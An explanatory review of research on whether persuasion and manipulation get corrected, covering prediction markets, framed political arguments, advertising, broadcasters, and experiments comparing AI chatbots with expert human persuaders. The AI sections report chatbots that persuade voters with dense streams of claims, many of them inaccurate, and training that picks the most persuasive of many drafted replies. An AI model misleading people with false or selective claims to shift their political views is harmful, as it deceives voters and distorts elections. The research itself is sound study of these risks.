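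Traders can have difficulty telling a manipulator from someone with better information. Smart and colleagues recount that in 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump and temporarily pushed up his odds on Polymarket. Trump won, so the bet may have been well informed, but other traders could not have told from the price alone whether it was.

Stronger evidence of manipulation comes from a Polymarket contract that paid out if Bitcoin's price rose over a five-minute period. Dai and colleagues found that after the contract launched in February 2026, large Bitcoin trades began arriving on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the last ten seconds of each period. The price partly reversed soon afterward. A side with a 90 to 100 percent chance of winning just before the close lost 1 percent of the time in normal periods, but 34 percent of the time when one of the largest late bursts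 of trading went against it. Based on their profits, 821 accounts were identified as likely manipulators. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in the affected periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

Traders couldn't fix the problem by betting against these manipulators, because the false Bitcoin price decided who won. Polymarket largely solved it in August 2026 by settling the contract on an average price instead of a single reading. The average was soon taken over the final 60 seconds. Accounts that had made $7.4 million from manipulated periods in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in an equally long period after it. This doesn't count as self-correction, because the platform made the change.

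False information can also move a market. Allyn (2026), in *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets and the midterms*, describes a stunt with fake polls that may not have been meant to rig the betting. A convincing fake poll could still change what traders think a contract is worth, and their own trades would then move the price.

### When people suspect manipulation

People may ignore an accurate price if they think someone has tampered with it. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. Eight traders bet on which of three possible states was the true one. Each trader knew one state that was false, and together they knew enough to identify the true one. Four "managers" watched the prices and voted on a policy. Each manager gained 400 points if the group chose the policy that matched the true state,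 lost 400 if it chose a wrong one, and gained 100 if it kept the status quo. In some rounds, two of the traders earned extra if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

The manipulators made prices less reliable. The true state had the highest price in more than 90 percent of rounds without manipulators, 75 percent when everyone knew they were present, and 68 percent when the other traders knew only that there was a 50 percent chance they were present.

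Suspicion also hurt managers' decisions when there were no manipulators. Managers who knew that a round had no manipulators voted for the policy with the highest-priced contract 89 percent of the time. Those who thought there might be manipulators did so only 76 percent of the time, although the highest price was just as reliable a guide. Their votes earned 237 points on average, compared with 374 for following the highest price. In rounds with manipulators, managers' votes earned less than the 100 points they could have earned by ignoring the market, partly because many voted against the highest-priced option even when the prices were a good guide.

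Before the 2026 US midterm elections, some experts had the opposite concern, that voters would trust live odds too much and blame fraud if the results differed, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026). Choo and colleagues' experiment suggests that a campaign could also benefit from too little trust. Without making any trades, it might be able to get people to ignore an unwelcome forecast by spreading a believable rumor of manipulation.

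## Competing political messages from human campaigns

Correcting a misled voter earns no money, as trading against a false price can, but a political campaign's opponents have their own reasons to reply. A counter-message has fully corrected a campaign's effect when people who received both messages hold, on average, the same attitude as a control group that received neither.

Most experiments on this subject study framing, which means emphasizing one aspect of an issue so that people give it more weight. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) asked Americans whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a political rally. 85 percent were in favor when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, compared with 45 percent when it began by mentioning the risk of violence. They objected that experiments like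 this usually give each person only one side, whereas in real politics people hear both. They also gave some people both arguments, and those people's answers followed their own general values more closely.

This result is encouraging, but it doesn't necessarily mean that people returned to their original view. Suppose 65 percent of people who hear both arguments favor the rally, halfway between the two one-sided results. If 65 percent of those who hear neither argument favor it, the arguments canceled out. If only 50 percent do, the free-speech argument had more influence, even though the result looks balanced. Only a control group that hears neither argument can distinguish the two cases.

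### Strong and weak arguments

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested how arguments affected the opinions of adults and college students on two issues, an extremist group's rally and a proposal to limit urban growth. They first had other people rate the strength of a range of arguments, so that they could set strong ones against weak ones. On urban growth, a strong argument in favor was that limits would preserve open space, and a strong argument against was that they would raise housing costs. A weak argument against was that the issue was too complicated for voters to decide. Some participants read one argument, some read the same argument twice, and others read various combinations of opposing arguments.

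In Chong and Druckman's study, two strong opposing arguments roughly canceled out. A strong argument beat a weak one, even when participants read the weak one twice. The weak argument could also leave people more favorable to the other side than if they had never read it. Chong and Druckman concluded that the quality of an argument matters more than how often people encounter it, and that competition changes the influence of framing but doesn't eliminate it.

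In these experiments, a strong argument is one that people find persuasive, whether or not it is true or even relevant. An alarming false claim could therefore beat a dull correction for the same reason that the open-space argument beat the one about complicated issues. The repetition in the experiment was also very mild, since participants read a weak argument twice in one sitting rather than hearing it every day for a year.

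### Messages separated by days or weeks

Participants in the 2007 experiments received the competing arguments together, but voters often hear one side days or weeks before the other. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) used two experiments to study what difference the delay makes. One was about the Patriot Act, which expanded US surveillance powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Arguments for the law stressed terrorism, and arguments against it stressed civil liberties. The other experiment was again about urban growth. Both experiments varied the order of the arguments and whether participants received them together or in separate sessions.

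Opposing messages canceled each other out when people received them at the same time. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. The same two messages could therefore produce quite different opinions depending on when people received them.

Suppose two opposing messages each move the average attitude by 6 points, and half of each effect fades every three weeks. If people receive both messages on the same day, the effects cancel out. If the second message comes three weeks after the first, only 3 points of the first effect remain, so the average ends up 3 points on the second side. Three weeks later, that lead has shrunk to 1.5 points. The second side would therefore benefit most from an election held on the day of its message, even though both effects are temporary.

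Some people gave the earlier message more weight instead. In the Patriot Act experiment, Chong and Druckman had some participants judge how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law as they read it, and gave others a task about the statements' wording. Forming a judgment while reading made people's opinions more stable, and they tended to keep those opinions when the opposing message arrived. In the urban growth experiment, Chong and Druckman measured participants' need to evaluate, a personality trait that reflects how readily people form opinions. People high in this trait behaved much like the Patriot Act participants who were told to judge each statement.

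The usual explanation is that people who evaluate a message when they receive it store their conclusion, which can outlast their memory of the arguments. Other people form an opinion only when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily. Careful reading therefore helps people resist a late campaign, but it also makes a later reply less likely to change their minds if the first campaign misled them.

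Framing effects do not always fade quickly. In *Getting Real* (2011), Lecheler and de Vreese had 625 people read a news story with a particular economic frame and measured their opinions immediately or after one day, one week or two weeks. The effect was surprisingly persistent, particularly among people with a moderate knowledge of politics. If early effects last this long, an opponent who waits has more to undo, and a later message is less likely to win simply because it is recent.

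### Repetition and choice

Repeating a message can make an opinion last longer even if it doesn't move the opinion much further. *Counterframing Effects* (Chong and Druckman, 2013) examined how well a message works against an earlier one. This depends on how firm people's opinions are when they receive the later message. Someone whose opinion is still weak may follow it. Repetition of the original message gives people more chances to form a firm opinion, which makes them more likely to reject the reply. How long a reply can wait and still work therefore depends on how much the first campaign repeats its message in the meantime.

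People can also supply the repetition themselves through what they choose to read. Most experiments don't give participants that choice, which Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) considered a serious limitation. *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* reports their framing experiment about health care policy, which ran over several sessions and let some participants choose what to read between the first message and the last. These participants kept the opinion they had formed after the first message and rejected the later one. The first message's effect didn't fade as it usually does, and early messages had about the same advantage as when the researchers repeated them several times.

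Druckman and colleagues attribute this stability to biased searching. A first message changes what people look for, and what they find then supports that message. A single message can therefore act much like a sustained campaign without any further effort by the campaigners. Biased searching also casts doubt on the idea that the latest message usually wins, because outside the laboratory people nearly always have some choice about what they read.

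The earlier experiments, in which participants read only what they were given, may still be fairly realistic for the many people who have little interest in urban planning and won't look up anything about it between messages. An early start matters most for people who care enough to search.

Participants may also have met the arguments before the experiment began. If a campaign has already persuaded most people, hearing its argument again in the laboratory will have little effect, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the argument is weak. The control group doesn't solve this, because its members have been exposed to the same campaign. In a long-running public debate, the control group's average shows what people think without the latest message, but it is much harder to find out what they would think if there had never been a campaign.

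### Unequal schedules

Opposing messages cancel out only if they are similarly persuasive, reach the same people and arrive close together. The timing is harder to match against a sustained campaign, because one well-timed reply is no longer enough.

Suppose the campaign in the earlier example, whose 4-point messages level off at a total effect of 8 points, sends one message a week, and half of the effect fades between messages. An opponent sends equally strong messages every two weeks. The opponent's effect reaches 5.3 points just after a message and falls to 2.7 a week later, so the first campaign's net advantage alternates between 2.7 and 5.3 points for as long as both campaigns continue. By sending half as many messages, the opponent cancels about half of the first campaign's effect.

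Real audiences get tired of repetition, which would help the side that speaks less often. But if repetition also makes opinions firmer, that side's replies become less persuasive, and the advantage of the side that speaks more often grows.

### Advertising when one side spends more

Field experiments show that the effects of real advertising can fade fast. In the opening months of the 2006 race for governor of Texas, researchers persuaded the incumbent's campaign to randomize the timing and volume of its television advertising across media markets. The campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio, while pollsters interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports that the ads had strong but short-lived effects on voting preferences. Most of the correction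 came from this fading alone, and the governor could have kept the advantage only by continuing to pay for ads.

Over a whole presidential campaign, the side that advertises more gains votes, but not many. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) compared neighboring counties that received different numbers of ads during the campaigns of 2004 to 2012 because they lay in different television markets. A one-standard-deviation increase in a party's advertising advantage raised its lead in the vote by about 0.5 percentage points, which would turn a tie into 50.25 to 49.75. The total amount of advertising had almost no effect on turnout.

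Researchers disagree about whether those extra votes come from persuasion. Spenkuch and Toniatti's evidence suggests that advertising changes which party's supporters turn out, in which case there may be no change of attitude to correct. By contrast, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) found in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, which covers elections from 2000 to 2018, that ads work mainly by persuading people. They also found much larger effects in races for lower offices, such as state attorney general or treasurer, than in presidential elections. One would expect this pattern if voters resist one-sided advertising by drawing on what they already know, since most people know a good deal about presidential candidates and very little about candidates for treasurer.

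*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) is the best-known evidence that campaigns hardly persuade anyone. It combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones on contact such as canvassing and mail, and the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact long before election day did persuade voters when researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded.

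Each of these experiments added a little extra contact to a race in which voters were already hearing from both parties and most of them supported one. The zero effect shows that one more leaflet makes no difference in such a race. It does not prove that the two sides cancel out, and it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if one party stopped campaigning and the other carried on.

### Broadcasters without a rival

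Russia's parliamentary election of 1999 comes closer to that situation. NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared areas with and without NTV. After accounting for other differences between the areas, access to the channel was largely a matter of chance. It lowered the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points.

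These numbers are many times larger than the effects of unequal advertising in US presidential elections. The elections differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but one plausible reason for the gap is that American voters who see fewer of a candidate's ads still hear about the candidate from many other sources. Russians without NTV had no other national channel independent of the government. NTV had its own political preferences, so the difference between areas with and without it measures the effect of adding a second side. It doesn't show which group had the more accurate picture.

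The conservative Fox News Channel entered a US market that already had several channels. Between October 1996 and November 2000, cable companies in 20 percent of US towns added it. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) used voting data from 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where the channel was available. They estimate that it convinced between 3 and 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because it is uncertain how many people watched.

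Control of a broadcaster can change quickly, and the direction of its influence can change with it. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) found that Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio reception while the Weimar government broadcast its own political news. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the stations broadcast Nazi propaganda, and the effect of radio reversed by the election that March. Later antisemitic broadcasts were most effective in places with a history of antisemitism and had a negative effect where antisemitism had historically been low.

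Hearing the other side can shift the views of even committed partisans, at least for a while. In *Consuming cross-cutting media causes learning and moderates attitudes* (2025), Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN, a rival channel with a different slant, for a month before the 2020 presidential election. The viewers learned about events that Fox had covered little, and some of their political attitudes became more moderate. Although CNN had always been available to them, most returned to their old viewing habits when the payments ended, and the effects largely faded.

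## AI against expert human persuaders

Opposing campaigns can cancel each other out when they are about equally persuasive, but that may stop happening if one side uses AI and the other relies on people. "Corrected" means the same here as it does for human campaigns. It helps to know whether skilled people can be as persuasive as an AI before asking whether a human reply can undo an AI's influence.

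*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners. Three of the experiments were about British policy. Listeners rated their agreement with a proposal, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person who argued for the proposal, without being told which it was, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between a persuader's listeners and this control group.

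The researchers used six leading models from four companies. They told the models to persuade by providing information, the method that Hackenburg and colleagues had found most effective in 2025. The table shows the human persuaders' results in points on the attitude scale.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
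| 87 tournament winners | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human persuaders were strong opponents. The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds. Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters also chose the issues. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. The best persuader in each of these three groups won £1,000.

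A debater who replied to the AI would leave the listener 4.6 points on the AI's side if the effects of opposing conversations added up, but they may not. In Chong and Druckman's experiments on competing arguments, a weak argument sometimes pushed people toward the side with the stronger argument.

Averages could hide a few gifted people who match the AI, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI. The method pulls individual estimates toward the group's average, which makes exceptional people harder to find. But even without that adjustment, only 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than expected by chance.

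The AI's lead was larger among listeners who initially favored the proposal less. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of starting attitudes and 3.7 points for someone three-quarters of the way up. Part of the difference is probably because people who already agree can't move much further toward agreement. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

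### Coached debaters and a slower AI

Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second experiment after about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practice against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written at any stage of those conversations. They then wrote messages that were 19 percent longer and made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

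Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages made much more difference. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. The researchers therefore limited one version of the AI to about 51 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying. This version tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of zero, give or take 1.7 points.

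In the essay *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, a former competitive debater points out that whether AI outperforms expert humans depends on what counts as a fair comparison. Holding both sides to the same speed and length would be fair in a debating contest. But a campaign has no reason to slow its AI down, so human advocates would have to answer the unrestricted version.

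The chat system put human persuaders at a disadvantage they wouldn't always have in a real campaign. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for the listener's reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might close some of the gap with the AI. A worker who got those answers from an AI might close all of it, but the replies would no longer be purely human.

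### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won mainly because it supplied more information. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in one conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37, and the slowed version about 12.

Groups of persuaders with a higher claim density were also more persuasive. Claim density accounted for 89 percent of the variation between the groups' average effects, and after adjusting for it, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. Listeners' ratings fit this explanation too. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them.

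The 89 percent figure is less conclusive than it sounds because it compares a small number of group averages. Long messages also differ from short ones in ways other than the number of claims, for instance by perhaps looking more expert or leaving the listener with less energy to object.

The coached debaters don't quite fit the explanation either. They added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than they were. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained the AI about 4 points. If equal proportional increases in claims always had the same effect, the slowed AI should have beaten the debaters by 3 or 4 points. Each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones or fitted them better to the conversation.

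Even so, people can't type anything like 37 claims in 14 minutes, and AI may be getting further ahead. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots (2026)* describes 1,500 conversations that used the same persuasion prompt as the 2025 study and many of the same issues. The chatbot made about two checkable claims per message, 2.9 times the average in the earlier study. The most obvious reason is that the model was newer, but the comparison wasn't controlled.

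### False claims

A persuader who makes so many claims risks being caught making false ones, so Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check each claim against the web. Accuracy varied widely between models, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less so.

Inaccurate claims persuaded listeners about as well as accurate ones. How much listeners suspected the persuader of lying was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

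A listener can resist a dishonest persuader by rejecting each false claim, or by noticing a few and then trusting the persuader less. Listeners could hardly reject each one when a claim came every 23 seconds. Trusting the persuader less would have worked only if suspicion rose with the number of falsehoods, and it barely did. If one model gives thousands of people the same false statistic, they will tend to make the same mistake, and a vote won't cancel it out.

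*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. Someone who receives 37 claims in one conversation can reject all of them but has time to inspect very few.

People can learn to distrust an AI if they find out it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with an AI adviser. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that was always right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always right persuaded them 38 percent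 of the time, and the one that was always wrong 48 percent.

Feedback protected participants only partly. In one of the experiments, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still changed participants' answers to a fifth question 61 percent of the time. The researchers had chosen that question because participants were unsure about it. Participants couldn't tell whether a bad adviser was mistaken or had been instructed to mislead them. Feedback this quick and clear is rare in politics, where a voter who hears a false claim about pensions may not learn the truth until after the election, if at all.

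Knowledge of the subject seems to help. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth made advisers more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers and paid human persuaders for steering them toward particular answers. Quiz takers chose a wrong answer 46 percent of the time when an AI argued for it and 35 percent of the time when a human did.

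With two options per question, 54 percent of answers were correct against a dishonest AI and 65 percent against a dishonest human. By Condorcet's reasoning, a large group of independent voters deciding by majority would get a question right if each voter were more than 50 percent likely to answer it correctly. But 54 percent is an average over easy and hard questions, so the AI could easily have pushed the majority to the wrong answer on the harder ones.

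### Human and AI before the same audience

Hackenburg and colleagues tested each persuader, AI or human, alone with a listener, with no opponent to contradict what the persuader said. Humans might do better in a direct contest with an AI, because they could point out false claims that the listener had missed. They might also do worse, if answering the AI's claims left them no time to make their own case.

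In 2019, IBM's Project Debater, an AI system built for debating, argued before a live audience for subsidizing preschool. According to *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, support for its side fell from 79 to 62 percent, while support for its opponent, the champion debater Harish Natarajan, rose from 13 to 30 percent. Yet 58 percent of the audience thought the AI had provided more enriching content, while 20 percent chose Natarajan. But the AI started with most of the audience on its side, so it had many more supporters to lose than to gain, and it was far less capable than the models of 2026.

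In a more recent study, *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran 100 debates between the language model Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced debaters, with five people judging each debate. The AI won 51.2 percent of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. Judges generally rated it higher than the human debaters for clarity and confidence, but about the same for evidence and for how convincing it was. The judges' own opinions tended to move toward the side they thought had won.

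That result suggests that a skilled person can answer an AI equally well when both address the same audience. But Llama 3.1 is older than the models in the British policy experiments. The judges had also agreed to read both sides of a whole debate, which many voters never do.

### Donations and real campaigns

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a fourth experiment to see whether persuasion changed what people did. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 human persuaders came from a firm whose canvassers had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. In the June 2026 version of the paper, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with the control group, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.4 pence.

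Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, fairly objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may tell us little about ordinary donations. The result still shows that people were willing to do more than move a slider on a screen. Surveys months later no longer detected the effect on donations, and the effects on attitudes had faded considerably.

Getting people to talk to an AI may be harder than persuading them once they do. Participants in these experiments were paid to take part. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted answered its chatbots. Even if every conversation moved a voter by 13 points, the average effect across all targeted voters would be about 0.2 points.

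Low response rates also limit human campaigners, so they don't remove AI's advantage, but they do make reach more important. If effects don't last or spread, a team of debaters who move people by 8 points and reach 2 percent of voters will have more influence than an AI that moves people by 13 points and reaches 1 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that, in mass persuasion, how many people receive a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

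The experiments tested only text conversations between strangers. People may do better face to face, where rapport could count for more, or when writing to someone who already trusts them. Linch thinks current AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion as a whole, which includes building relationships and starting mass movements. He bases this estimate more on the apparent lack of real-world effects than on the experiments. But an AI campaign that moved an electorate by a fraction of a point would be very hard to notice, so the lack of visible effects is better evidence against large effects than against small ones.

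### Who gains from persuasive AI

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. In the first, influence goes to those with the best access to the most capable systems, probably governments, large companies and well-funded campaigns that are already influential. Their opponents could still reply, but with less persuasive messages.

In the second, both sides have equal access, and influence goes to the companies that supply the AI. A supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for. Suppose both sides in a referendum on raising the pension age pay for the same model. If it produces forceful arguments for the increase but hedged arguments against it, the side in favor has an advantage that its opponent can't remove by spending more. The opponent could switch to another company's model, so a supplier's power depends partly on how much more persuasive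 its model is than the next best one.

Cheap, widely available persuasive AI could also help small charities, local activists and people who represent themselves in court compete with richer opponents. It could even leave people better informed, because it persuades largely by supplying information. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that whether it does depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the persuasion it replaces, since human campaigns also mislead people.

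## Chatbots that argue for candidates and policies: cost and personalization

The experiments with debaters and canvassers measured how persuasive an AI is once someone has agreed to talk to it. A campaign also has to get people to talk to the AI, and it may hope to be more persuasive by tailoring its argument to each person. Larger experiments on policies and elections provide evidence on both points. Participants in these experiments didn't hear from an opponent or talk to each other, so the researchers could measure how much persuasion a correction would have to undo, but not whether the correction would happen.

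### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement with that position on the same scale as in the experiments with debaters. They had to complete only two exchanges to be paid, but they averaged seven exchanges over nine minutes.

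Conversations changed people's minds more than written messages did. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. Reading GPT-4.5's message moved participants by 6.9 points, and talking with it moved them 3.6 points more than that.

The researchers also varied the models, their training and their instructions. The persuasive effect was 9.4 points in the average condition, and the table shows how many points each change added.

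| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Persuasion training for open-source models | 2.3 |
| Instruction to provide information | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Persuasion training for commercial models | 0.6 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the difference between them came from changes OpenAI made in the later stages of training. Those changes mattered more than a tenfold increase in computing power.

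The persuasion training in the table used a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. Hackenburg and colleagues report that this raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so a campaign with little money could run a fairly persuasive chatbot without any AI company's permission.

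More persuasive chatbots also tended to be less accurate. An automated fact-checker rated 81 percent of claims as accurate overall, but telling the newer GPT-4o to provide information, rather than giving it other instructions, lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues picked out the combinations of model, training, instructions and personalization that they expected to be most persuasive. Chatbots using these combinations moved participants by 15.9 points on average, and moved those who had initially disagreed by 26. They also made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which about seven (30 percent) were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average condition.

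The inaccurate claims seem to have been a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This limits what fact-checking can do, because refuting every false claim would leave the true ones, which may be responsible for most of the effect. David Rand, a senior author of the study, says in Waldron (2026), *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, that a case built entirely on accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out. A fact-checker who examines only what the chatbot said won't supply the missing facts.

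### Elections in three countries

In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on real elections. In the test on the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans said whether they preferred Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Studies find AI chatbots have the persuasive power to change political opinions* (2025), the chatbots were instructed to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to begin by gently acknowledging the participant's views.

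The chatbots had a modest effect on Americans who opposed the promoted candidate. Two months before the election, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. Waldron reports much larger effects, about 10 points among opponents of the promoted candidate, in similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around their countries' 2025 elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also reports double-digit effects in Lin and colleagues' experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

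The effect may have been smaller in the US because Americans already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris, just as advertising has less effect in presidential races because voters already know the candidates. The ballot measure fits this explanation, since few people have a settled view on psychedelics policy. The explanation fits Canada and Poland less obviously, because people there had presumably heard plenty about their own candidates. But information clearly mattered, since the chatbot became far less persuasive when Lin and colleagues stopped it from using facts.

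In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts. A campaign that uses a chatbot may therefore spread falsehoods without intending to, and one side may do so more than the other.

Commentators disagreed about how impressive these effects were. Vargiu and Nai think AI persuasion is on a different scale from political advertising, which they say shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), another commentary on the two studies, describes the chatbots as effective persuaders but not extraordinary ones. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Estimates of advertising's effect in real elections include people who ignored the ads, whereas everyone in these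 experiments had agreed to take part.

### Whether tailoring helps

People worried about tailored political messages well before chatbots existed, especially after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica became notorious for allegedly "microtargeting" voters in 2016. A language model makes tailoring cheap because it can write a different argument for every voter.

The best-known evidence that tailoring works comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of the debaters received personal information about their opponents. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic message with one written for the individual reader. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*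 (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) made a similar comparison using arguments of around 200 words. The table shows their results beside those of the large UK study.

| Study | What the AI knew | Compared with | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Personal information about its opponent | GPT-4 without the information | Odds of greater agreement 49% higher, but not statistically significant |
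| Argyle and colleagues | The reader's demographic data | A generic AI message | No clear gain |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | The reader's demographic attributes | An untailored AI message | No detectable gain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The listener's initial attitude and reasons, often with demographic data | AI conversation without the information | 0.4 points, on top of 8.5 |

Salvi and colleagues became known for a larger number than the one in the table. They found that the odds of people moving toward their opponent's view were 81 percent higher against GPT-4 with personal information than against a human without it. Because that comparison changes both the debater and the information, measuring the effect of tailoring alone requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). In September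 2026, Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, and the plausible range for the effect runs from 3 percent lower odds to 128 percent higher.

After the correction, the studies hardly conflict. Salvi and colleagues' range is wide enough to include no gain, a small gain like the one in the UK study, or a large gain. The UK study had far more participants, and its estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.6 points. Salvi and colleagues' result is weak evidence for a large effect, though it is a reason to keep looking for one.

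The designs also differ in ways that could produce different results even with unlimited participants. A chatbot that starts with no information about a listener learns something from each reply. If a man says he is worried about his mother's care home, any competent chatbot will talk about care homes. An experiment on conversations therefore measures what personal data supplied in advance adds to this tailoring. Lin and colleagues' chatbots all tailored their arguments to participants' stated preferences, so that study can't show how much the tailoring contributed.

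In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, tailoring changed how the argument was presented but not its substance. Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* that the researchers checked the messages and found the same core claims in every group. A real campaign might instead talk to homeowners about property taxes and to parents about schools. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) also caution against reading too much into their own null result. They had tested one model with one kind of instruction, and they expected that later experiments might find an advantage.

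Some of the more positive findings about personalization come from asking people what they think of a message. In Matz, Teeny and colleagues' *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), participants rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. They were also willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used such messages. But people can like a message without changing their minds, particularly if they already agree with it.

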